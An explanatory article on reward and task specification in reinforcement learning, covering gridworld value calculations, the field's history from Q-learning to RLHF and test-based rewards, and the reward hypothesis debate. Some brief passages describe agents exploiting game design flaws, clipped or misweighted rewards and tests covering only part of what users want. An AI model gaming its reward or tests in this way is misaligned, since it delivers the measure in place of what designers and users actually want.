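# Reward and task specification in reinforcement learning

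## How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and it is the only thing in the setup that marks an outcome as good or bad. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play Go, robots that walk and, more recently, language models. In every case, somebody has to decide what earns reward and how much. For most of the field's history, researchers treated that decision as the definition of the task, and according to the influential reward hypothesis, any goal can be expressed this way. Researchers who study reward and task specification examine how far that is true and what happens when the rewards don't match what the designer intended.

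The reward evaluates the agent's behavior but does not include a correction. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, a trainer supplies the right answer to each example, and the error is the gap between that answer and the program's own. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares a reward to the score a film critic gives, since a critic can mark a film down without knowing how to make a better one. A reward can be based on consequences alone, even if whoever assigns it does not know what the agent did. This makes reinforcement learning useful where nobody can specify the correct action, but it also means that the agent has only the rewards to learn from.

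### Once round the loop

A small example has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe it in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent moves on a board four squares wide and three high, with a wall on the second square of the middle row. It starts at the bottom left. The top right square gives a reward of +1 and the square just below it gives −1. Reaching either one ends the run, or episode. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows the +1 square as a flag and the −1 square as a fire.

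The agent can move up, down, left or right, but the floor is slippery. In the textbook version, a move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1. Abel and colleagues raise the total slip probability to 0.35. An agent that runs into the wall or the edge of the board stays where it is.

In one pass through the loop, the agent observes that it is on the bottom left square and picks an action, such as up. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new square, usually the one above, and a reward, which is 0 for an ordinary square in the simplest version. The agent then observes its new square and picks again.

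The **state** is the description of the situation on which the next step depends. In the grid world, the agent's square is a sufficient state because where the agent lands depends only on its current square and the direction it moves. Its earlier route makes no difference, which is called the Markov property. In many real problems, the agent cannot observe the full state. For example, a robot's camera does not show what is behind a door. The grid world avoids this difficulty by letting the agent see exactly where it is.

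A **Markov decision process**, or MDP, describes all this with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. Most definitions add a starting state and a discount factor, explained below. Without the reward, the MDP would still fully describe the board and its slippery floor, but not what anyone wants done there.

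A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. On a dry floor, a fixed list of moves such as up, up, right, right, right would be enough. On the slippery floor, all five moves go as intended only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). After one slide, the agent would make the remaining moves from the wrong squares. So a policy has to cover every square, including those the agent would reach only by accident.

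### Return and value

The agent's objective is to make the total of its rewards as large as possible over the long run, and that total is the **return**. A plain sum works for a game that always ends. If a run may go on forever, though, the sum can be infinite, and two infinite sums give no way to choose between policies. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, considers taking the average reward per step, but whenever the total is finite that average shrinks to zero. The usual remedy is to discount, which means multiplying each later reward by a further power of a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

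return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent walks to the flag in five moves without slipping. Its rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The final reward is multiplied by 0.9⁴, so the return is about 0.66. If the walk took nine moves, the return would be about 0.43. Discounting therefore favours short routes even without an explicit penalty for delay. It also keeps the return finite when rewards continue forever. A reward of 1 on every step, for example, adds up to 10. Gao also interprets γ as the probability that there will be another step. At 0.9, the agent behaves as though each step had a 10% chance of being the last.

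The 0.66 comes from one lucky run. Over many runs, the agent slips, loses time and occasionally ends up in the fire. With the textbook's slip probabilities, the best policy earns about 0.55 on average from the starting square. That average is the square's **value** under the policy, the return an agent can expect from there onwards.

Gao gives the values for a common variant, in which every ordinary step costs 0.04 and there is no discounting. The starting square is at the bottom left:

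| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.918 | flag, +1 |
| 0.762 | wall | 0.660 | fire, −1 |
| 0.705 | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.388 |

Stepping onto the square beside the flag and stepping into the bottom right corner both give a reward of −0.04, but the two squares have different values. The square beside the flag has a value of 0.918 because the flag is one move away. The corner has a value of only 0.388 because the fire is directly above it, and an agent trying to leave may slide into the fire. People new to the subject often confuse the reward an agent receives with value, which is a prediction of the reward to come. Estimates of value can be wrong, and much of learning consists of making them more accurate.

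The agent acts on values. From the third square of the bottom row, the flag is three moves away by the direct route, which runs right beside the fire, and seven moves away by the route back through the start and round the wall. An agent that looked only at the next reward could not choose between them, since every move gives a reward of −0.04. Gao instead averages the values of the squares where each move might land. Going left gives 0.8 × 0.655 + 0.1 × 0.660 + 0.1 × 0.611, which is 0.651. Going up gives 0.632, which is 0.019 lower, so the best policy is to go left and take the seven-move route.

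### Learning from reward

That calculation used the slip probabilities and a finished table of values, but a learning agent starts with neither. It has to keep trying moves, including ones that do not look best so far, because it has no experience by which to judge a move it has never made. Two broad families of methods turn this experience into better behaviour, and many systems combine them.

Methods in the first family learn values. The agent keeps an estimate for every square, all zero to begin with, and corrects each estimate using the next one:

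new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × estimate for the next state − old estimate)

Here α is the step size, which sets how far each correction goes. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and ordinary steps give a reward of 0. The first time the agent steps from the neighbouring square onto the flag, it has predicted 0 and receives 1, so the estimate for the neighbouring square rises halfway, to 0.5. On the next run, the agent reaches the neighbouring square from the one to its left. It receives no reward, but the neighbouring square's estimate of 0.5 is worth 0.45 after discounting. The estimate for the square on the left was 0, so it rises halfway to 0.45, reaching 0.225. Over repeated runs, the estimates also rise for squares farther from the flag, mostly through steps that give no reward.

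The quantity in brackets is called the temporal-difference error because, as Barto explains, it is the difference between predictions made at different times. The agent could instead wait until the end of the run and correct every estimate towards the return it actually got, but then it would learn nothing during a long run. The agent can also learn to choose moves, as well as judge squares, by keeping a separate estimate for each move in each square and usually taking the move with the highest estimate. Q-learning, one of the best-known algorithms in the field, works this way.

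Methods in the second family adjust the policy directly. The agent keeps a probability for each move in each square and plays out a run. If the run ends at the flag, the agent somewhat raises the probability of each move it made, in the square where it made it. If the run ends in the fire, it lowers those probabilities. This is crude, because a successful run may include a pointless bump into the wall, which gets credit along with the other moves. Marvin Minsky called this difficulty the credit assignment problem. The errors partly average out over enough runs, since pointless moves turn up more often in poor runs than in good ones.

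Value estimates can make credit assignment more precise. In an actor–critic method, one part of the agent (the actor) holds the policy and another (the critic) predicts the return. The actor reinforces an action when the result is better than the critic predicted, and can do so before the run ends.

In all of these methods, the reward is only a number that goes into a sum. If the designer swapped the +1 and the −1, the same code would learn to walk into the fire just as effectively.

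### The task, the reward and the learned goal

Suppose the designer's instruction for the grid world is to reach the flag as quickly as possible. Abel and colleagues observe that this instruction does not distinguish between ways of failing. An agent that walks straight into the fire and one that stands on the starting square forever both fail to reach the flag, but most people would think walking into the fire is much worse.

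A reward of +1 at the flag, −1 at the fire and 0 elsewhere ranks the flag above standing still, and standing still above the fire. It doesn't show whether the designer meant the fire to be exactly as bad as the flag is good. Somebody with a cheap toy robot and somebody with an expensive one might both write −1 because it is the obvious opposite of +1. But the size of the penalty affects which risks the agent takes. Without discounting, a gamble with a 60% chance of the flag and a 40% chance of the fire has an expected return of 0.2, so an agent maximizing this reward will take the gamble rather than stand still for a return of 0. The owner of the expensive robot might prefer that it stand still.

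Nor did the instruction mention whether a cautious detour is acceptable. The reward settles that too, and it does so through a number that looks like a detail. Gao keeps the flag at +1 and the fire at −1, leaves out discounting, and changes only the reward for an ordinary step:

| Reward per ordinary step | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the fire |
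| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to the flag and accepts some risk of the fire |
| −0.04 | Goes the long way round from anywhere on the bottom row |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Takes no risk at all; beside the fire, it pushes against the wall until a slide carries it clear |
| Above 0 | Never leaves the board |

The discount factor can have a similar effect. With no cost per step and no discounting, an agent on the third square of the bottom row takes the long detour. Changing only γ, to 0.9, makes its best move up, past the fire. A designer who picks 0.9 to keep the sums finite also determines how close the agent will go to the fire, very possibly without noticing. *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture for students at Edinburgh (Abel and Herrmann, 2025), gives the example of a task in which the agent should reach its goal safely and "avoid lava at all costs". The ±1 reward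 with a discount of 0.9 does not express that requirement, though it looks like a sensible reward for a board with a hazard.

So it helps to keep three things apart:

- The task is what the designer wants done, however it is written down. On this board it might be to reach the flag, by a detour if need be, and on no account to burn.
- The reward used in training is the set of numbers the agent actually receives, together with the rule for adding them up.
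- The goal the agent acquires is whatever the trained policy turns out to pursue, including on boards it has never seen.

The last two can differ even when the reward is exactly right. For example, an agent might see a picture of the board, with the flag in the top right corner on every training run. A policy of heading for the flag would then earn the same rewards as a policy of heading for the top right corner. It becomes clear which policy the agent learned only when someone moves the flag.

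In 2018, DeepMind's safety team made a similar distinction between an ideal specification (the "wishes"), a design specification (the "blueprint") and a revealed specification (the "behaviour"), according to Analytics India Magazine. The first two correspond fairly closely to the task and the training reward. The third differs slightly from an acquired goal, because the agent would have behaved the same way on the training boards whether it had learned to seek the flag or the corner.

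## How the field grew and who supplied the reward at each stage

In the late 1990s, researchers in reinforcement learning had little practical reason to distinguish the task from the reward. Most of them worked on small problems they had devised themselves, so the person who set the task also wrote the reward, often in a line or two of code. Over the next twenty years they moved on to games, which already had a score or a winner. Supplying the reward became a large part of the work only when they turned to robots, cars and conversation, which have no built-in score.

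### The position around 2000

In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine in which a pleasure signal would make tentative changes permanent and a pain signal would cancel them. As Barto recounts, the idea of learning from reward then stayed at the margin of artificial intelligence for decades. Much of its modern mathematical form dates from the 1980s. Chris Watkins, then at Philips Research Labs in England, learned about Markov decision processes from a 1962 book in which every probability and reward was assumed to be known. In a memoir, *Reinforcement Learning: some history*, Watkins recalls asking what an animal or agent could learn if it lived inside such a process and had to explore it one state at a time. His answer was Q-learning, which he described in a thesis submitted in 1989. In Q-learning, somebody decides what earns a reward before the agent starts learning where the rewards are.

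Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, in 1998. ACM (2025), the Association for Computing Machinery, describes it as still the standard reference in the field, with more than 75,000 citations. Sutton and Barto wrote that a reward function "defines the goal" in a reinforcement learning problem, and that a complete specification of an environment, rewards included, defines a task. They counted the computation of the reward as part of the environment even when it happens inside a robot's body. Otherwise the agent could simply "decree that the reward has been received". Their examples suggest how little work they expected a reward to need:

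| Task | Reward in the 1998 textbook |
|---|---|
| Teach a robot to walk | In proportion to forward motion on each step |
| Escape from a maze | −1 for every step before escape |
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | +1 for every step without a failure, or −1 at each failure |
| Collect empty cans | +1 per can, perhaps with a penalty when the robot bumps into things or somebody yells at it |
| Run a vat of bacteria | The rate at which the vat produces the useful chemical |
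| Play chess or checkers | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 otherwise |

Mathewson (2024) writes in *The Reward Problem* that the reward in the pole-balancing problem came from the people who designed the simulation, who decided what was good and coded it. The same is true for the rest of the table, except that the rules of chess and checkers already determined who wins.

Sutton and Barto recognized that a plausible choice of reward could fail. In one of their exercises, a designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and finds that the robot shows no improvement. Every run that ends in escape has a return of exactly 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward does not favor faster escapes. With a reward of −1 per step, those two runs would have returns of −10 and −10,000.

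They also advised designers not to use the reward to hint at how to do the task. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s had learned from a substitute for winning. Samuel measured its play by its advantage in pieces, which Barto notes is highly correlated with winning. The program came to play better than Samuel but never reached expert level. It is hard to say how much of that failure was due to the measure and how much to the computers of the time.

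### TD-Gammon

The most impressive system of the 1990s was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM. It was a neural network that estimated, from any position, each side's chances of winning normally or winning a "gammon", which is worth double and occurs when the loser has not taken any checkers off the board. TD-Gammon played both sides of every game and always chose the move with the best expected outcome. It learned from temporal-difference errors, and its only reward was the result at the end of each game.

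The network began with random weights and played so badly that its first games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, where people need 50 or 60. Tesauro (1995) reported in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that a version given only the positions of the checkers learned to play at a strong intermediate level in 200,000 games. It matched Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from records of expert play and used features he designed by hand. When Tesauro added those features to the new program, it surpassed every earlier backgammon program.

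| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Three leading players, two of them former world champions | 51 | Lost by 13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | Lost by 7 points |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | Lost by 1 point |

These are small samples for a game with dice, but experts also changed how they played. For thirty years almost all of them had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, one that a program imitating experts would have had no way to discover. A few top players tried it in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from competition.

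Tesauro's reward left out backgammon's rare triple-value win and the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes during a game. He added a formula for doubling after training. These omissions did little harm, because winning the simplified game takes nearly the same moves as winning the real one.

Barto's student Robert Crites took the approach outside games. Inspired by TD-Gammon, he trained a controller for four simulated elevators in a ten-storey building, a system with more than 10²² possible states. After 60,000 simulated hours, which took four days on a workstation, the controller did better in simulation than the best rules Barto's group knew of. Nobody installed it in a building. Good elevator service has no set definition, so whoever picks the measure has to decide what is acceptable. Average waiting time is an obvious choice, but a controller can keep it low while leaving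 a few people on the top floor waiting for a very long time.

### Doubts before deep learning

Some researchers doubted the standard view well before reinforcement learning became famous. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1964 that a machine of this kind may deliver what its owner asks for instead of what the owner should have asked for. In Exercise 3.2 of their 1998 textbook, Sutton and Barto ask students whether the framework can usefully represent all goal-directed learning tasks, and whether they can think of any clear exceptions.

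On 7 November 2005, Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan gave a talk at Stanford titled *Rethinking State, Action, and Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. In the abstract, Singh (2005) credits the existing formulations of all three with more than a decade of rapid progress, then proposes to go beyond them. For actions, he described "options", which let an agent choose extended courses of behaviour as well as single moves. For reward, he described work on intrinsic rewards, which come from the agent's own learning or curiosity, for example when it meets something it could not predict. Extrinsic rewards are given for outcomes in the world, such as reaching a flag. He planned to spend most of the hour on state and only a brief part on reward. Singh was asking what kinds of reward an agent should have, which is a milder challenge than denying that a reward can define a task.

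In 2007 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, whom Mathewson quotes, observed that designing rewards "takes a lot of trial and error". In 2009 Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto published a paper called *Where Do Rewards Come From?* As Mathewson describes their account, an agent evaluates its situation by a reward function that it cannot change during its lifetime, and an outer process like evolution shapes that function over many lifetimes. The reward that helps an agent most may therefore differ from the measure by which the outer process selects agents. For example, animals enjoy sugar, though evolution selects them for having descendants.

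These questions still interested only a minority of researchers. The more pressing problem was that agents often failed to learn even when nobody disputed the reward.

### Atari and the game score

The reward for chess or Go is as easy to write as the one for backgammon, yet researchers who tried Tesauro's method on those games had less success. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) describe a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case. Tesauro had himself offered the dice as a reason, since they push a learner into positions it would not have chosen and help bring every game to an end. Without dice, two random players may shuffle their pieces back and forth forever and never receive a reward.

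Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London company, revived the combination of reinforcement learning and neural networks using video games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. Their program, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), took the last four screen frames in greyscale as input and used a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimated the future reward for each joystick action. It also stored its most recent million frames of experience and learned from random samples of them, because successive frames are nearly identical and learning from them in order can make the network's estimates diverge.

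DQN's reward was the change in the game's score. In 2013, researchers tested it on seven games with the same network and settings. It did better than all earlier methods on six and better than an expert human player on three. A larger study followed in *Nature* in February 2015. According to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a summary of that study, the new version beat earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached at least 75% of human performance on 29.

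That percentage needs some care. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about the 2015 results, gives the formula:

100 × (DQN's score − score of random play) / (human score − score of random play)

If random play scores 200 on a game and the human, a professional games tester, scores 1,200, then an agent's score of 950 counts as 75%. This percentage compares the agent's points with those of one kind of skilled player, and doesn't measure whether the agent plays anything like a person.

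These rewards came from the games' programmers, who had decided decades earlier what deserved points. The emulator (software that imitates the console) tracked the score, so researchers could give the agent a new task by loading another game, without writing a reward. They could therefore test a single learning method on dozens of tasks and attribute the result to the method.

Mnih and colleagues altered the reward because some games give points in ones and others in hundreds, which made it hard to use the same learning rate for all of them. During training, they replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1, but they judged the agent by the real score, so the training reward already differed from the score used for evaluation. An agent trained this way gets the same reward for a 10-point target as for a 500-point one. If it can collect either two small targets or one large one in the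 same time, it will prefer the small ones and end up with 20 points instead of 500. The researchers acknowledged that the change could affect performance, but accepted it because it made learning more stable.

The score could also be a poor measure of skill. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier project in which researchers evolved game-playing strategies by replaying identical games many times, and some of the strategies exploited design flaws in the games. In some games the score came too rarely to be useful. DQN scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must make a long series of correct jumps and climbs before earning any points. An agent that starts with random moves almost never gets that far. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, researchers did not report success on 57 Atari games until 2020, when they used an agent with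 a higher-level controller that adjusted its learning from game to game. That agent, DeepMind's Agent57, added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations to the game score, an intrinsic reward of the general kind Singh had discussed fifteen years earlier.

### Go and chess

In board games, the rules supply the reward once, at the end of the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and 0 for every earlier move. It learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. It combined this learning with a search through possible future moves. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, three games to none.

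Mathewson points out that even this reward depended on someone's choice of rules. A game of Go between people ends when both players pass, and they then agree on which of the remaining stones are dead. A program that plays millions of games against itself needs a result without negotiation. DeepMind used the Tromp–Taylor rules, under which a computer can score any final position. They differ from other rule sets only in a few rare cases, so the difference hardly mattered for play.

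In 2017 DeepMind trained programs without human games, first AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, and then AlphaZero, which also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. For each position, AlphaZero's network estimates which moves look promising and how the game is likely to end. A search uses these estimates to examine the most promising lines, and AlphaZero picks its move from the results. After each game, training moves the network's prediction of the outcome towards the actual result, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Gams (2025), in *2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award*, reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of self-play and eventually reached a rating above 3,500. No human player has reached 2,900. The four-hour figure is a little misleading because DeepMind used thousands of specialized processors to play the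 training games.

AlphaZero is the best evidence for the textbook's advice to reward winning and nothing else. Chess programmers had spent decades working out how much a bishop or a safe king is worth. AlphaZero learned to judge positions better than their programs did, using only whether each game ended in a win, draw or loss. But self-play gave it a steady supply of informative results, because an agent playing a copy of itself faces an opponent of equal strength and wins often enough to learn, however badly it plays at first.

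### When winning was too little to learn from

The large video-game systems of 2018 and 2019 could also be rewarded for winning, but their designers did not always find that enough. A match of *Dota 2*, played between two teams of five, usually lasts most of an hour, and an agent makes thousands of decisions before it learns who won. OpenAI therefore rewarded its system, OpenAI Five, with a weighted sum of many signals from the game. People who knew *Dota* well chose the weights at the start of the project and, by OpenAI's account, adjusted them only a few times. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, in two straight games.

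Mathewson also describes an OpenAI experiment in which an agent was rewarded only for winning and penalized only for losing. It learned about ten times more slowly than with the extra rewards, and its progress levelled off for a while partway through. The extra rewards therefore sped up learning, but they also built the designers' opinions about good play into the reward. OpenAI's researchers were aware of this risk and wrote that they had tried not to craft the reward too closely to their own expectations.

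DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, reached the game's top league in 2019 and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Its main reward came from winning and losing, but it also used records of human games, partly because an agent that learns from scratch rarely finds a sensible strategy in such a large game.

Sony built a racing agent for *Gran Turismo* that beat champion drivers. Its designers first rewarded fast progress round the track and penalized leaving the course, hitting walls and losing grip. The agent learned to drive fast, but when it came up behind a quick opponent it followed instead of overtaking, because it was already earning plenty of reward for progress and overtaking risked a crash. The designers added a separate reward for passing. They also wanted the agent to respect racing's rules of sportsmanship, which they described as important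 but underspecified. A race has a winner, as a game of Go does, but the designers wanted more than a win, and they found out what their reward was missing by watching the agent drive.

### Why games made reward and task look the same

In a game like Go, the reward can hardly differ from what the designer wants. The rules define winning, a computer can apply them, and a researcher who wants a strong player wants nothing else from the program. Tesauro wrote in 1995 that board games have clear-cut performance measures and rules that are easy to simulate. When he considered future uses in robotics and financial trading, he worried about losing the simulator. He noted that a trading program might have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from, but he did not ask where its reward would come from.

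In a game, a strange move that wins is a good move, so when TD-Gammon preferred an opening that experts had rejected, they studied it and adopted it. Outside games, a strange way to get a high score often means that the designer left something out. Barto argues that an optimizer's tendency to maximize its objective exactly as written matters less in simulation and in games, where people can tolerate the worst that can happen. If a *Gran Turismo* agent drives into a wall, for example, someone can restart the race.

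Treating the reward as a fixed part of the environment also had a scientific justification, because it let laboratories compare their algorithms fairly. If each laboratory wrote its own reward, none could tell whether a better result came from a better algorithm or an easier reward. Some researchers go further and argue that the field's job is to optimize whatever reward it is given, so where the reward comes from is someone else's concern. Mathewson, of Google DeepMind, has heard this objection and responds by asking whose concern it is. He also doubts that researchers can learn much about rewards in general from success on rewards they chose themselves.

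The division of labour produced DQN and AlphaZero, and the field would probably not have learned to train such systems if each project had begun with a debate about goals. But it depended on someone else having already defined success, as generations of players had done in Go. As Mathewson puts it, researchers had programmed the environments, but "we do not program the world".

### Tasks without a score

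The 1998 textbook includes a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, with a reward of +1 for each object and a small penalty for jerky movement. The designer chooses the size of the penalty. If each quick, clumsy transfer incurs a penalty of 0.2, the arm still gains 0.8 per object, which gives it some incentive to work roughly if that saves time. If the penalty is 1.2, each such transfer loses 0.2, and an arm that has not yet learned to move smoothly does better by staying still. The penalty that reflects what the factory's owners want lies somewhere between these values, and no rulebook specifies it. Designers of self-driving cars face the same choice with more at stake when they weigh progress against comfort and collisions. Gams notes that badly specified rewards have led experimental robots to spin in circles.

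Some robotic tasks resemble chess more than driving because they have a definite end. ACM singles out a robot hand that solved a real Rubik's Cube after doing all its reinforcement learning in simulation. Anyone can check whether a cube is solved, and the physical handling made the task difficult.

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, even as a list of weighted signals, so developers of language models turned to human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers from best to worst, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. According to ACM, this was the second phase of training for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Hired labellers supplied examples of what they preferred, and a trained model extended those preferences to other answers, whereas the programmers of Atari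 games had fixed the points in advance.

From 2024, developers returned to rewards more like those in games. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how its R1 model had learned from mathematics and programming problems. A program computed the rewards by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the code against tests. Like a win at Go, such a reward is easy to compute and needs no human judge. But unlike the rules of Go, which define winning completely, a set of tests covers only some of what a user wants from a piece of software.

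By then reinforcement learning had moved to the centre of the field. On 5 March 2025, ACM gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for developing the "conceptual and algorithmic foundations" of reinforcement learning. The announcement lists AlphaGo and ChatGPT among the achievements of the approach. The two rely on closely related mathematics, but AlphaGo's reward came from the rules of Go, while ChatGPT's came from people's opinions of its answers.

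Researchers are also taking the methods into industry. Adam White of the University of Alberta co-founded a company that applies reinforcement learning to water treatment. At a conference in Edmonton in May 2026, he argued that the field needs real problems to produce better algorithms. *Upper Bound Diary* (2026), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's account of the conference, reports his complaint that researchers can tune their methods endlessly to do well on very specific tests, a habit he called "the greatest sin of our field".

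Another speaker, Soumya Ranjan Sahoo of the software company NTWIST, described a factory scheduling system that uses reinforcement learning to adjust when machines break down or workers change shifts. Its algorithms are designed to minimize idle machinery and scheduling conflicts. Sahoo illustrated its success with a different measure, the time a maker of drill heads needs to produce an order, which fell from about 56 days to 12. The two measures evidently improved together in that factory, but a busy machine can also be making parts that nobody has ordered yet, so a manager who cares about delivery times would have to track both.

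## The reward hypothesis and the conditions under which it holds

Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook left students to look for goals that reinforcement learning could not represent. In 2004 Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, according to which all of our "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected sum of a number the agent receives at each step. This statement is informal and can be read in several ways. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) formalizes it and identifies exactly which goals it covers.

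### Sutton's claim, phrase by phrase

The phrase "goals and purposes" is the part of the hypothesis most open to interpretation. If a goal can be a rule for how to behave, the hypothesis is nearly trivial, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Any policy can be made optimal by giving the agent +1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But whoever writes this reward must already know the right action in every state, so the agent has nothing left to find out. The hypothesis is more interesting when a goal describes results, such as a clean kitchen or a won game, and the agent has to work out the behaviour.

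Sutton claims only that goals can be "well thought of" as reward maximization. A squirrel that wants nuts doesn't need to have a number in its head, as long as some reward would rank its options in the same order as its goal does.

"Expected value" means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If one courier earns £50 every day and another earns either £100 or nothing on a coin toss, their expected earnings are equal, so an agent rewarded in pounds has no reason to prefer either job. "Cumulative sum" means that each step adds its own reward to the total, perhaps with a discount.

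"Scalar" means one number instead of a list. Bowling and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that should balance safety, punctuality and energy use. To give it a scalar reward, someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a unit of electricity, and how many units are worth a small risk to a pedestrian. The agent "receives" the number either by computing it from its own observations or by getting it from an outside designer, and Bowling and colleagues cover both arrangements.

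One argument for the hypothesis is that rewards can express many kinds of goals. The number can come from a formula, a game score or a person pressing thumbs-up, so it can represent goals that people recognize but nobody knows how to define. A scalar reward also gives an agent a basis for every decision, because any two numbers can be compared. The hypothesis would also simplify artificial intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right and every goal can be expressed as maximizing reward, then fully solving reinforcement learning would solve AI.

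Sutton still builds on McCarthy's definition. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said that a system without one is "just a behaving system". He argued that an agent can learn during its ordinary life only if something in that life, such as reward, shows whether it has done well. A language model that learns to imitate human text has no such standard, he said, because the text records what somebody said but not whether it was the right thing to say. Patel objected that predicting the next word is a goal, but Sutton replied that it isn't a substantive one because the prediction does not influence what comes next. He was more willing to accept that a model trained on mathematics problems has the goal of finding a proof.

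Patel also asked how an agent could pursue a goal like building a company, where the payoff might come after ten years. Sutton answered that the agent can learn from changes in value, its prediction of future reward. A founder who makes progress becomes more confident of eventual success, and that increase reinforces the steps that led to it. In chess, capturing a piece similarly raises the predicted chance of winning and reinforces the moves that led to the capture.

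This is a good argument for giving agents goals, but it does not show that every goal can be expressed as a reward. A delivery robot told to keep its average accident rate below a limit also has a standard for judging its behaviour, but such limits are hard to express as rewards. Sutton described the reward function as "arbitrary". It could be winning for a chess player, nuts for a squirrel, and, for animals in general, avoiding pain and pursuing pleasure, perhaps with something added for understanding the world better. Combining these animal goals into one number requires a rule for how much pleasure offsets a given amount of pain.

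### Whether reward is enough for intelligence

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. They distinguished this bolder claim from the reward hypothesis, under which every goal has a matching reward. They argued that an agent pursuing almost any single reward in a rich enough world would develop perception, memory, language and other abilities along the way.

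Neither claim implies the other. Even if some human goals cannot be expressed as rewards, a squirrel that maximizes food may need intelligent abilities, such as recognizing nuts, remembering where it buried them and misleading its rivals. Agents also might not become intelligent by maximizing reward, even if every goal can be expressed as one.

Silver and colleagues illustrate their idea with an agent that receives a reward of +1 for every round pebble it collects. The agent must tell pebbles from other stones and pick them up to collect a few, but to collect a great many it may have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines or found a company. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames together from wins and losses. Go programmers had treated these as separate problems and had trouble combining the solutions. The idea also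 explains why an ability exists: for example, an animal that can tell crocodiles from logs is less likely to be eaten.

*Reward is enough* acknowledges that Go and the other environments in its examples are far narrower than the natural world, and it gives no guarantee of how quickly an agent would learn. This makes its claim hard to test. If an agent collected pebbles for years and never learned to talk, a defender could reply that its world was too simple or its learning algorithm too weak. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a critic called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that the paper repeats its conclusion instead of offering specific evidence. A reinforcement learning course at McGill University presents the thesis as a thought experiment.

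*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) traces the thesis to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economic theory, and to radical behaviourism in psychology. Silver and colleagues had partly anticipated the comparison with behaviourism by noting that their agent can build and use an internal state, which behaviourists left out of their explanations. This answers the charge that the thesis ignores what goes on inside the agent, but not the charge that it treats all motives as one.

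### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues return to the 2004 hypothesis and set aside the origins of intelligence. They define a history as a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as everything a household robot sees and does before lunch. Because chance affects what happens, a policy produces a probability distribution over histories, which economists call a lottery. They define a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories. The definition does not refer to the environment, which only limits the histories an agent can bring about.

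They also need a rule for comparing policies that run forever. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, its lottery over histories always ranks at least as high, even if it ranks lower before then. They apply the same rule to expected total rewards. They also let the discount depend on what just happened. A constant discount of 0.9 gives the usual discounted return, a constant discount of 1 gives a plain sum, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode.

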